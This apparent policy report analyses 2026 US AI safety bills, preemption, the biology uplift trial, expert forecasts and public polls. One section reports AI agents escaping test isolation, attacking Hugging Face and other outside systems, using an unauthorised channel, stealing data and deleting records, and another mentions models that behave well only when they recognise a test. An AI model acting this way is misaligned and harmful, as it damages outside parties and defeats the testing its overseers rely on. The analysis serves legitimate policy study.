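The AEGIS draft would make it hardest to stop a model. The Commerce Department would have to make a detailed case to a federal judge, who would decide every question without deferring to the department or to the evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how a suspension would harm the developer, its users and the public. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) cites a critic who objects that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model in use. A judge who followed the text closely could therefore weigh only the harm from suspending it.

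Hashim also criticises the draft for letting evaluators certify themselves and for never allowing the government to set safety standards. Developers could then choose the least demanding evaluator, a problem Weil also sees with auditors hired by companies.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI judged the draft more favourably, calling it "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had offered, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. A judge's approval would also protect companies from a government that wanted to punish them. Anthropic had reason to worry, since the Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February and suspended its best models in June. The draft would have prevented a repeat by forbidding any other agency to suspend a model.

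Anthropic promised to revise the draft's wording on state laws. Six weeks later its CEO, Dario Amodei, outlined stronger legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists his proposals, which include risk assessments before training, government power to block unsafe models, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to build the next one.

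### Fifty casualties and an "imminent" risk

California's threshold for catastrophe is a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, and several of these texts now use it. The FRONTIER Act and the AEGIS draft also require the risk to be imminent before the government can stop a model.

A legislator mainly worried about extinction has no reason to object that a threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage is too high. The NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 did an estimated $10 billion of damage without AI, and the world recovered. Some observers consider the threshold high because a model could cause 40 deaths without meeting it.

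The requirement that a risk be "imminent" is a bigger obstacle. The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent risk as one that is "present or impending" but gives no probability or period of time. Suppose one model will almost certainly help a criminal kill 60 people next week, and another has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a pandemic that kills 10 million people within five years. The expected deaths are about 60 for the first model and 10,000 for the second, but only the first clearly poses an imminent risk. The requirement also works badly for open-weight models, because their release is irreversible and could come years before anyone uses them in an attack.

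The argument for requiring imminence is that officials could otherwise shut down a company on speculation. Emergency powers should be narrow, as long as another rule deals with slower dangers. The SAFE AI Act's federal safety standards would do this, as would the MONITOR Act's licences. The FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards and the AEGIS draft would never allow them, so under either one a danger that was grave but not imminent could go unaddressed.

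### Whether Congress should override state law

Companies and many Republicans want a single federal law to replace the state laws. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* summarises their case that consistent national standards would help innovation and reduce fragmentation. The three states' laws differ, for example, in how quickly companies must report an incident, but they are based largely on the same text, so the burden of complying with each is fairly small so far.

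There is also a democratic argument for a single national law. Developers usually sell the same model in California and Ohio, so a strict California rule can determine what Ohioans are able to use, even though they can't vote in California.

Opponents fear that Congress would replace state protections with something weaker. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a June draft called the Great American AI Act. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the draft's three-year freeze on state rules. According to Broadband Breakfast, they warned that technology companies would "weaponize" the freeze in court.

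Supporters of state laws often add that states can experiment and learn from one another. That argument works for chatbots and hiring software but not for global catastrophe, which would strike every state at once. The better argument for keeping state laws against catastrophe is that no federal law exists, and a weak one could be hard to strengthen once passed.

A compromise gaining ground is a federal "floor", which would let states keep stricter rules but not weaker ones. If Congress required incident reports within seven days, New York could keep its 72-hour rule, but the federal deadline would replace California's 15-day one. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Trahan proposed a floor for the FRONTIER Act in November, after the July version had blocked new state duties on transparency, audits and incident reports.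 None of the three main bills would now override stronger state laws. Courts would still have to decide which law is stricter when one requires better audits and the other requires faster reports.

According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), a separate Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but it would also override state AI laws.

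### President Trump's opposition

President Trump has resisted both state and federal rules. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. In June 2026 he issued an order creating a voluntary framework for developers to give the government early access to new models for up to 30 days. The order stated that this did not authorise mandatory licensing. AP reports that he has encouraged "self-policing" and dismissed calls to slow down as the work of "negative forces".

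His administration has nevertheless restricted models case by case. Besides suspending Anthropic's models, it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners, then approved a broad launch in July, according to the Center for American Progress. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect write this practice into law. A White House body has also given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, a year before Illinois starts requiring audits, though the accord the companies signed in September is voluntary.

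Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at 259 to 173 or more in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each house. If every member votes, that requires about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate, but the SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer so far.

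### Three restrictions that took effect

The most forceful restriction of 2026 came from US export controls, not an AI safety law. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, Anthropic said the controls forced it to halt access to two of its models on June 12. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

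The suspension lasted about 19 days. If the two models were worth $50 billion a year to their users, the figure used earlier for a hypothetical delayed release, the suspension cost those users about $2.6 billion. The true loss was smaller to the extent that they could switch to other models, but it would still be far larger than a year of disclosure costs for the whole industry.

The episode proved that the government can quickly cut off a hosted model and then reverse the decision, but it is much weaker evidence that officials can tell which models to stop. In August, Mark Warner's office (2026) published a letter in which five Democratic senators complained of unpredictable oversight and opaque standards for judging a model's risk. The FRONTIER Act would require an order to state its basis and the conditions for ending it, so a company would at least know what to fix.

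OpenAI voluntarily paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI (2026) says in *Managing frontier AI risk* that frontier training now runs without a live internet connection and that a central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds. Eleven days is about 3 percent of a year, a modest loss of time if the new containment works. But OpenAI decided for itself when the work was safe to resume, and a company under more pressure from rivals might have resumed sooner.

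Anthropic's delay was longer but may slow AI progress less. In November Amodei announced that the company had postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues, and other developers have not stopped.

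A three-day delay would have to cut extinction risk by only about 0.004 percentage points, or one chance in 24,000, to break even by the earlier count of lives, in which a one-year delay had to cut it by half a percentage point. Whether Anthropic's delay achieves this depends almost entirely on the security and alignment work done during the six weeks, because three extra days give the rest of the world very little time to prepare.

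## Tests and incidents: what has been observed of the danger

In 2026 researchers published the largest controlled trial so far of whether AI helps beginners with dangerous biology. That year, AI models from several companies also broke into real organisations during tests. Neither the trial nor the break-ins came close to a catastrophe, so legislators have to judge how much precaution this evidence justifies.

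### A controlled trial in biology

Language models do very well on written biology tests, which has raised fears that a chatbot could coach someone through making a biological weapon. But laboratory work also takes manual skill, which written tests don't measure. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues therefore tested 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, in a real laboratory for eight weeks (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and 76 to use the internet without AI. Each person had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Nobody taught them the techniques, and the assessors didn't know who had used AI. The models ran without the filters that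 normally block dangerous requests.

Four of the 77 AI users (5.2 percent) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the other 76 (6.6 percent), a difference that could easily be chance. AI users did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 69 percent succeeded against 55 percent, but even that gap narrowly missed statistical significance. They also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplies a beginner's chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with an uncertainty range from 0.74 to 2.6. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

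So few people finished that the trial could have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to complete the central tasks. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of completing them only about 36 percent of the time. The result is good evidence against a large boost from the models of mid-2025, but not against a modest one.

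A modest boost could still matter if the harm is large enough. Suppose there is a 0.1 percent chance each year that someone deliberately starts a pandemic costing $10 trillion. If AI multiplied that chance by 1.4, the expected loss would rise by $4 billion a year. Ten developers might together spend $100 million a year on safety paperwork, which would be worthwhile if it removed at least a fortieth of the added danger. But the trial can't rule out a multiplier of 1, in which case AI adds no danger for the paperwork to remove.

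Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or equip a laboratory, so the tasks were easier than a real attempt. But the models are more than a year old, and specialised biology tools have improved since.

Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 major developers released new models with stronger safeguards because their own tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This is compatible with the trial, which could not rule out a 2.6-fold improvement either. The developers had not demonstrated the danger, but their caution was reasonable because filtering dangerous requests is much less of a burden than withholding a model.

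### Break-ins during tests

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents was far larger than it first appeared. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that roughly 700 agents attacked the company directly over six days, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an unauthorised channel. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were looking for answers to a very difficult hacking test. Some agents refused to take part. Most already had the answer they needed but wrongly predicted that the grader would require more, so the attack did not improve their scores.

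After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its records and eventually found four cases in which its Claude models had entered outside systems. The models were taking tests that required breaking into a fictional target. They had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Meta then disclosed a similar case, and the UK AI Security Institute reported one in which it had deliberately given a Claude model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

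| Case | Why the model could reach outside systems | Known harm |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, several models | Agents got out of an isolated test | They took credentials and some private data from Hugging Face and made part of the data public |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 | Configuration error | 15 outside systems installed its malicious software, and it entered a security company's database |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Configuration error | It downloaded a company's user data in bulk and deleted records |
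| Anthropic, research model | Configuration error | It entered outside accounts, then stopped when it recognised that they were real |
| Anthropic, early Claude Opus 4.6 | Configuration error | It took passwords, viewed one person's data and changed settings |
| Meta, one model | Configuration error | It broke into a company and reportedly altered its internal systems |
| UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 | Testers had allowed access | It took unauthorised actions on the live internet |

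These seven pieces of evidence are not all independent. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that one contractor, Irregular, built the tests in all four of Anthropic's cases. According to Cyprus Mail's *Meta AI model hacks company during cybersecurity test* (2026), Irregular also ran Meta's test and told reporters that the same fault had occurred again.

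OpenAI called its incident a "warning shot" and paused some of its training. Anthropic at first considered its cases closer to operational failures, but after a longer investigation it concluded that the models had also behaved badly. They tended to dismiss evidence that their targets were real, and kept pursuing the task even when doing so could cause harm. Anthropic did not find that the models had tried to hide anything or had any goal beyond the assigned exercise.

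Outside experts put more of the blame on people. Gallagher, Manson and Robertson report in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* that Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said many in his field would consider the testing sloppy. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* relays the objection that the hacks would not have happened without prompting, so it is unclear whether the models were escaping on their own.

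The objection has some force, because the companies had told the models to hack something and had switched off the usual safeguards. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold with the settings it uses for customers. But nobody had told the models to attack these victims. In the British case there was also no configuration error to fix, so keeping tests offline would not prevent every such incident.

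### What the incidents can and cannot establish

An incident can prove that a failure is possible. After July 2026, no developer can credibly assume that its agents will stay inside a test because they have been instructed to.

Nobody can calculate from these cases how often an AI agent would attack someone in ordinary use. Anthropic found its first three incidents among 141,006 test runs, or about one in 47,000. Yet when it recreated the Mythos 5 situation in a simulation, the model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models behaved similarly about 30 percent of the time. The test runs may include many in which the model had no opportunity to do harm, and the simulation was designed to tempt the models.

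The number of known incidents also depends on who has looked. Anthropic's first search missed its earliest case, which happened in January and came to light only in August. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, OpenAI agents hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites, and OpenAI did not disclose this until Reuters reported it. METR (2026) made an initial scan of its own tests and found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders. Gregory Allen, a former US defence official, told Gallagher and colleagues that nobody knows how widespread autonomous AI hacking is.

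These delays weaken any argument that treats years without known incidents as evidence of safety. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, such years reassure society, which is reasonable for a disaster everyone would notice. But people also judge the danger by the absence of smaller failures, and in the spring of 2026 there seemed to have been none, even though AI models had already broken into outside systems.

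Estimating the chance of a catastrophe from the incidents is harder still. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 5 percent chance that AI is heading for a catastrophic loss of control, and that break-ins like these would be 90 percent likely in that case. If careless testing makes them 60 percent likely even when AI is on a safe path, then by Bayes' rule the break-ins should raise the legislator's estimate only to about 7 percent. If they would be just 10 percent likely on a safe path, the estimate should rise to 32 percent. People who disagree about the incidents mostly disagree about how likely they would be on a safe path, which can't be estimated from the incidents alone.

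The evidence is strong enough to justify cheap precautions such as isolating tests, monitoring agents and reporting escapes. An OpenAI team noticed unauthorised internet access in late May, about six weeks before agents used stolen credentials at Hugging Face, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp its significance. This partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that small failures will come before large ones, but it also shows that an early warning does not always prevent a larger incident. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* explains.

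The case for restricting whole classes of models is weaker, partly because defenders need those models. Gallagher and colleagues report that Hugging Face analysed the attack with a Chinese open-weight model because it could not rely on an American one. The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act cited the break-in to support a bill they had already drafted. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that the draft was dated three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

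### The evidence dilemma and evidence-based policy

The biology trial illustrates Bengio and colleagues' evidence dilemma, the choice between acting on weak evidence and waiting too long. Hong and colleagues finished their experiment in August 2025 and published it in February 2026. By then the models they had tested were already going out of date, but a legislator who acted earlier would have had to guess.

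Governments can ease the dilemma by requiring companies to produce evidence, but researchers disagree about how much evidence a rule should need. In 2024 the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that legislators should demand a high standard of evidence before adopting "highly committal" policies. They also wanted a plan, made in advance, for how policy should respond to possible developments. In 2025 Bommasani and a larger group proposed more specific measures, including incentives for testing before release, disclosure of safety practices, and legal protection for outside researchers.

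*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) objects that a high standard of evidence favours delay, because the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose, and researchers study what is easy to measure. Unprecedented harms leave no data until they occur. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine times successfully before it exploded on its tenth launch. Even if the chance of disaster had been 10 percent per flight, the chance of nine successes in a row would have been 39 percent.

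Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence on AI with those that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used to delay regulation. They point out that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors, including a vice president at Meta, had company ties that it did not disclose. The article should have disclosed them, but the comparison with tobacco only partly fits, because scientists had extensive data linking smoking to lung cancer by the mid-1960s and nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophe. A call for more evidence can also be sound even if an industry benefits from it.

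Casper and colleagues usefully distinguish two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI, and the paper accepts that scientific uncertainty can be a reason to postpone them. Process rules govern how developers work, for example by making them register large models, assess risks or report incidents. Uncertainty is a reason to adopt process rules, because they produce the missing evidence.

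They list 15 process goals. By their count, the EU had fully adopted nine as of February 2025 and the United States one. US state laws have since added several, including incident reporting and whistleblower protection. They consider the downside of requirements such as registration "practically negligible". That is too optimistic as a claim about the whole list, since risk assessments can divert safety staff from more important work. But Bommasani's 2025 proposals overlap heavily with the list, so the remaining dispute is mainly about how much evidence a substantive rule should need.

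### If-then commitments

Legislators can postpone that decision by making a duty depend on what is later observed. Holden Karnofsky describes this approach in Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). An if-then commitment has the form "if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place", where X is called a tripwire. The developer delays deployment or development until the protections are in place. Transformer noted that the blueprint in Bommasani's 2024 article closely resembles this approach.

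Karnofsky's example of a tripwire is a model's ability to give a malicious novice a substantial chance, for instance more than 10 percent, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. A developer whose model reached it would have to stop users from getting such help and terrorists from stealing the model. Hong and colleagues ran a test close to the one he had in mind, with a harmless substitute for the weapon. Only about 5 percent of participants who used AI completed even that simplified work, so the models of mid-2025 were probably below the tripwire.

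People who disagree about the danger can accept the same commitment, because it requires protective measures only if tests find the capability. If the capability never appears, the only expense is the tests, so a false alarm is much less burdensome than it would be under an immediate restriction.

The weak point is that a test has to detect the danger early enough for protections to be in place when they are needed. Suppose a dangerous ability doubles every four months, a developer tests for it every six months, and the protections take another four months to build. The ability could grow almost sixfold between one test and the day the protections are ready, so the developer would have to set the tripwire at about 18 percent of the dangerous level. If the developer stopped development while it built the protections, it could set the tripwire at 35 percent. Karnofsky recommends such a safety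 buffer, but a wider buffer also restricts more models that are still harmless.

A buffer doesn't help if the test gives the wrong answer. Even three tests could all miss a dangerous model if it behaves well whenever it recognises a test, a problem that AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* also mentions. If the tests instead failed independently and each caught the model 80 percent of the time, all three would miss it less than 1 percent of the time.

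Developers knew that the models involved in the break-ins were good at hacking, because the tests measured that skill, but Anthropic's pre-release checks had not shown how recklessly a model might use it. A rule triggered by capability alone would have missed this. The harm also occurred before or during testing, so a duty that begins only at release would have come too late for OpenAI's research model.

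Companies may also explain away a tripwire once they have crossed it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that people in 2020 would have promised to pause if AI showed deceptive or misaligned behaviour, and that models have since shown such behaviour, or come close, without any pause. This is a reason to worry that standards shift, but the lack of a catastrophe since then could also mean the imagined tripwires were too sensitive.

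Karnofsky expected voluntary commitments to be too weak in the long run and wanted regulation to back them. California's SB 53 does this only partly, because companies still write their own conditions. An independent tester with authority to interpret those conditions might have settled the Midas Project's complaint against OpenAI.

Karnofsky recommends if-then rules for a small number of discrete disasters that people can prevent. For risks that build up through many smaller incidents, he prefers noticing problems and reacting to them. Fraud and discrimination mostly build up this way, so a regulator doesn't need a tripwire to know when to act.

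## Surveys and forecasts: the probabilities that the argument uses

Tests and break-ins can show what AI systems can do, but there are no past AI catastrophes to count, so the probabilities in the debate come from asking people. Researchers have asked AI scientists, risk specialists, and "superforecasters", who have unusually good records at predicting world events. The answers range from almost zero to near certainty and depend heavily on how the question is worded.

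### The newest forecasts

The most recent figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026 it asked how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of the world's people within five years. The median expert gave very different answers for slow and rapid AI progress.

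| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

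Combining the table's figures into a single probability requires an estimate of how likely rapid progress is. The institute first reported 23 percent, but a reader of *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the panel, objected that this was not a probability. The experts had predicted what share of the panel would later say that the rapid scenario fitted best, and the institute corrected its report. If every path other than rapid progress carried the slow-progress risk, the chance of catastrophe by 2100 would be about 3.8 percent with a 23 percent chance of rapid progress, and 6 percent with a 50 percent chance.

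The experts thought smaller disasters were much more likely. Their median estimate was a 62 percent chance that AI causes an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster said 70 percent, and the public said 35 percent. Experts and superforecasters both gave even odds that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2035, so the experts' figures imply a chance of roughly 31 percent by then. They most often expected it to start with errors in critical infrastructure or with cyberattacks. California's SB 53 covers events of about this size, so a legislator can defend a similar law without relying on any estimate of extinction risk.

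### Earlier estimates

In 2022 the institute ran a tournament in which superforecasters and experts on various dangers spent months trying to persuade one another. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster at 0.38 percent. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives the tournament's result as roughly 3 percent, which is the experts' figure alone. The difference matters for policy because the superforecasters' whole estimate is smaller than the one percentage point that the $100 billion rule in the earlier example had to remove.

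The largest survey of AI researchers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), dates from October 2023. The 2,778 respondents had all published at leading AI venues. The researchers put three versions of the extinction question to different random groups.

| What the researchers estimated | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
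| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high probabilities. A legislator who considers every respondent equally likely to be right should use the mean, which is about three times the commonly quoted 5 percent.

The same researchers were divided on how fast AI should progress. When asked what speed over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 35 percent chose slower, 38 percent faster and 27 percent the current speed. Most therefore did not favour slowing down, despite a substantial estimate of extinction risk, but 70 percent wanted society to give safety research a higher priority.

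### How wording and participation change the numbers

Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so answers to the second question in the table should have been lower than answers to the first. They were higher, and the difference between the means is unlikely to be due to chance. Naming a specific cause apparently made the outcome seem more probable.

Wording can have much bigger effects. Grace and colleagues cite research from the tournament that asked college graduates to estimate existential risk from AI. Those who first saw example odds for rare events gave estimates nearly a million times lower than those who didn't. AI researchers may be less easily swayed, but their forecasts of progress also shifted with the wording. They gave a 50 percent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation,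 they gave the same chance by 2116, even though an occupation is largely a collection of tasks.

Only 15 percent of the researchers contacted took part. If 40 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of extinction, but only 20 percent of those who did not respond would have said the same, the share among all the researchers contacted would be 23 percent. Grace and colleagues tried to prevent this kind of bias by keeping the invitation vague and offering $50, and they found no sign of large bias.

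Participation bias can be severe when people attend an event because of its topic. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of about 50 percent among people at a Harvard event, who answered a question adapted from the researchers' survey. Self-selection explains only part of the tenfold difference from that survey, because the organisers had also added the word "unimpeded" to the question and AI had advanced since 2023.

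Experts disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance at 99 percent, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, who puts it at practically zero. Its survey found that many AI experts knew little about the main ideas in AI safety. Grace and colleagues found that people who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher probabilities. These people may have learned something the others had missed, or they may have studied the subject because they were already worried.

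### Whether forecasters have been right about AI

Nobody can score a forecast of extinction, but some forecasts of AI progress can now be checked, and several were too slow. Respondents to Grace and colleagues' survey expected AI to need 27 years for an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI's agents solved one in under three years. One early success doesn't show that the odds were badly judged, but another group also underestimated AI progress in biology. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, most participants thought AI would not match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

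The Forecasting Research Institute's current panel still expects general progress to take decades. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected AI to outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation in 2050, assuming it does so this century. If the panel again underestimates the pace of progress, the rapid-progress row of its catastrophe forecast deserves more weight.

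Forecasters who underestimate the speed of AI progress may still overestimate the danger, because a capability may lead to less harm than they expect. The biosecurity experts put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI matched the virologists, which it soon did. But Hong and colleagues' trial found that models from about the same time did not clearly make beginners more likely to complete the central laboratory tasks. A high score on written troubleshooting may therefore be weak evidence that a model can help novices build a virus, in which case the fivefold increase was too large.

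### Forecasts that depend on policy

An estimate that the total risk is 5 percent doesn't show how much of that risk a rule would remove. The biosecurity study is unusual because its participants estimated the effect of specific measures. When they assumed that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert's estimate of the yearly risk rose to 1.25 percent. It fell back to 0.4 percent when they also assumed that two groups of measures were in place. AI companies would keep their most advanced models' weights private and add safeguards against users who try to bypass restrictions, and the law would require sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

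The measures would reduce the annual risk by 0.85 percentage points. At $10 million per life, an epidemic that killed 100,000 people would cost $1 trillion, so the reduction is worth about $8.5 billion a year. If there is only a 10 percent chance that the imagined capability exists at the time, the expected benefit falls to $850 million. Either amount could easily exceed the cost of screening DNA orders. A ban on releasing the weights of advanced models is harder to judge, because it would also deny those models to researchers and defenders, and because the 0.4 percent figure reflects the combined effect of the ban and screening.

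Saeri and colleagues studied more dangers but less specific policies. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's reasons and can revise their answers. In late 2025, 272 experts judged 24 AI risks over the next five years. The experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome if nobody adopted further measures against AI risk. With "pragmatic mitigations", they put only five above 10 percent.

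The drop from 18 risks to five counts every risk whose estimate fell below 10 percent, even one that fell only from 10.5 to 9.5 percent. For the most severe risk, AI with dangerous capabilities, the average estimate was 21.5 percent without mitigation and still above 10 percent with it, so the experts expected mitigation to remove at most about half of the risk. A loss of $100 billion could also count as catastrophic, although it is less than a hundredth of the estimated cost of Covid-19 to the United States. These figures are much higher than most extinction estimates partly because they cover much smaller events.

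MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, argues that a 10 percent chance of catastrophe in five years would be intolerable under most risk-management frameworks, and that AI therefore needs enforced rules. Calling the risk intolerable is reasonable if the estimates are roughly right. The need for enforced rules doesn't follow from the forecasts, because the mitigation scenario combined efforts by companies and governments, and the experts never estimated what an enforced rule would add to voluntary action. Saeri and colleagues also caution that their numbers summarise beliefs and are not measured frequencies.

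The Forecasting Research Institute's slow and rapid scenarios, in which the risk by 2100 is 2 and 10 percent respectively, do not show how much a government would reduce the risk by slowing AI down. Progress might be slow because the technology proves difficult, which would make the world safer without any law. A government that held back a technology capable of rapid progress would face different dangers, including developers abroad who did not slow down. The AI Futures Project's estimate of Anthropic's delay does concern a specific restraint, but it is an estimate of days gained, not of risk removed.

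### When a regulator overestimates the danger

*Dark Speculation* proposes a way to quantify disasters that nobody has seen. It builds on an exercise in which the US government asks insurers to estimate what they would have to pay after imaginary terrorist attacks. In one scenario, a car bomb with 100 pounds of TNT and radioactive caesium explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta, with the time and wind direction specified.

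For AI, an agency would write similarly detailed stories of catastrophe, and a separate group of underwriters would estimate how often each might happen and how much damage it would do. If λ is the yearly frequency and ξ the average loss, the expected yearly loss is

λ × ξ

The agency would add this to the losses from past disasters, publish the result and write another story. Analysts who rely only on past disasters leave out most of these scenarios, so they underestimate the total.

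Regulators can also act on a probability that is too high. *Dark Speculation* defines a "red line event" as one whose expected loss would lead a regulator to prohibit or delay AI. Suppose a $2 trillion disaster has a true yearly chance of 0.1 percent, for an expected loss of $2 billion a year, and the regulator's red line is $10 billion. An anxious analyst who puts the chance at 1 percent calculates an expected loss of $20 billion, and the regulator delays the technology. If the delay costs users $50 billion a year, that is 25 times the true expected loss.

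Keeping the writers and underwriters apart is meant to prevent this, because someone who did not invent a frightening story can judge it more sceptically. But if the underwriters are anxious too, the procedure can cause a false alarm that a less imaginative regulator would have avoided by never considering the story. This is more likely in the early rounds, when one extreme scenario carries more weight.

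The remedy works in the model only if underwriters correct their estimates enough when a story is exaggerated. Insurers may be able to do that for a car bomb, because they know what explosions do to buildings. But they have no claims records for an AI catastrophe, and *Dark Speculation* acknowledges that imagined events can't be checked against reality. The model also leaves out the benefits of AI, so a regulator who followed its red line could block a system whose benefits outweighed its risk.

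The stories may be more useful than the numbers. In one, a terrorist uses AI to design a nerve agent, makes it in a borrowed laboratory and releases it on the New York subway. Writing out the steps shows that the authorities might stop such an attack by monitoring the laboratory's supplies, however unlikely the attack is.

### What the public thinks

Americans are worried about AI and want more regulation. In an October 2026 poll by AP-NORC, a survey research centre, 64 percent of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent said the pace was about right and 8 percent said too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans chose "too fast". Even when the Pew Research Center offered "not sure" as an answer, 63 percent still said "too quickly", according to its *Roughly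 two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026).

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys that recruited people at random, excluding opt-in polls. All five found more negative than positive views of AI, though the size of the gap varied. In Pew's survey, 52 percent were more concerned than excited and 9 percent were more excited than concerned, while many of the rest chose a middle option. In Quinnipiac's, 55 percent said AI would do more harm than good and 34 percent said it would do more good than harm.

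Wording matters more when the subject is extinction. Roser reports that 73 percent of Americans told Quinnipiac they were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. A month later, only 33 percent saw a "high risk" of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Both results can be true because people can worry about a danger they consider unlikely, and neither measures how likely extinction is.

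*Americans are increasingly concerned about AI*, from The Brighter Side of News, reports that in early 2026, 65 percent of respondents said the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 8 percent said it had done too much. Even among people who expected AI's effects to be very positive, 43 percent thought the government had done too little. Such support justifies spending legislative time on AI regulation and weakens the claim that only a worried minority wants it. It doesn't fully answer Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about legitimacy, because a majority can hold a controversial belief that reasonable people reject.

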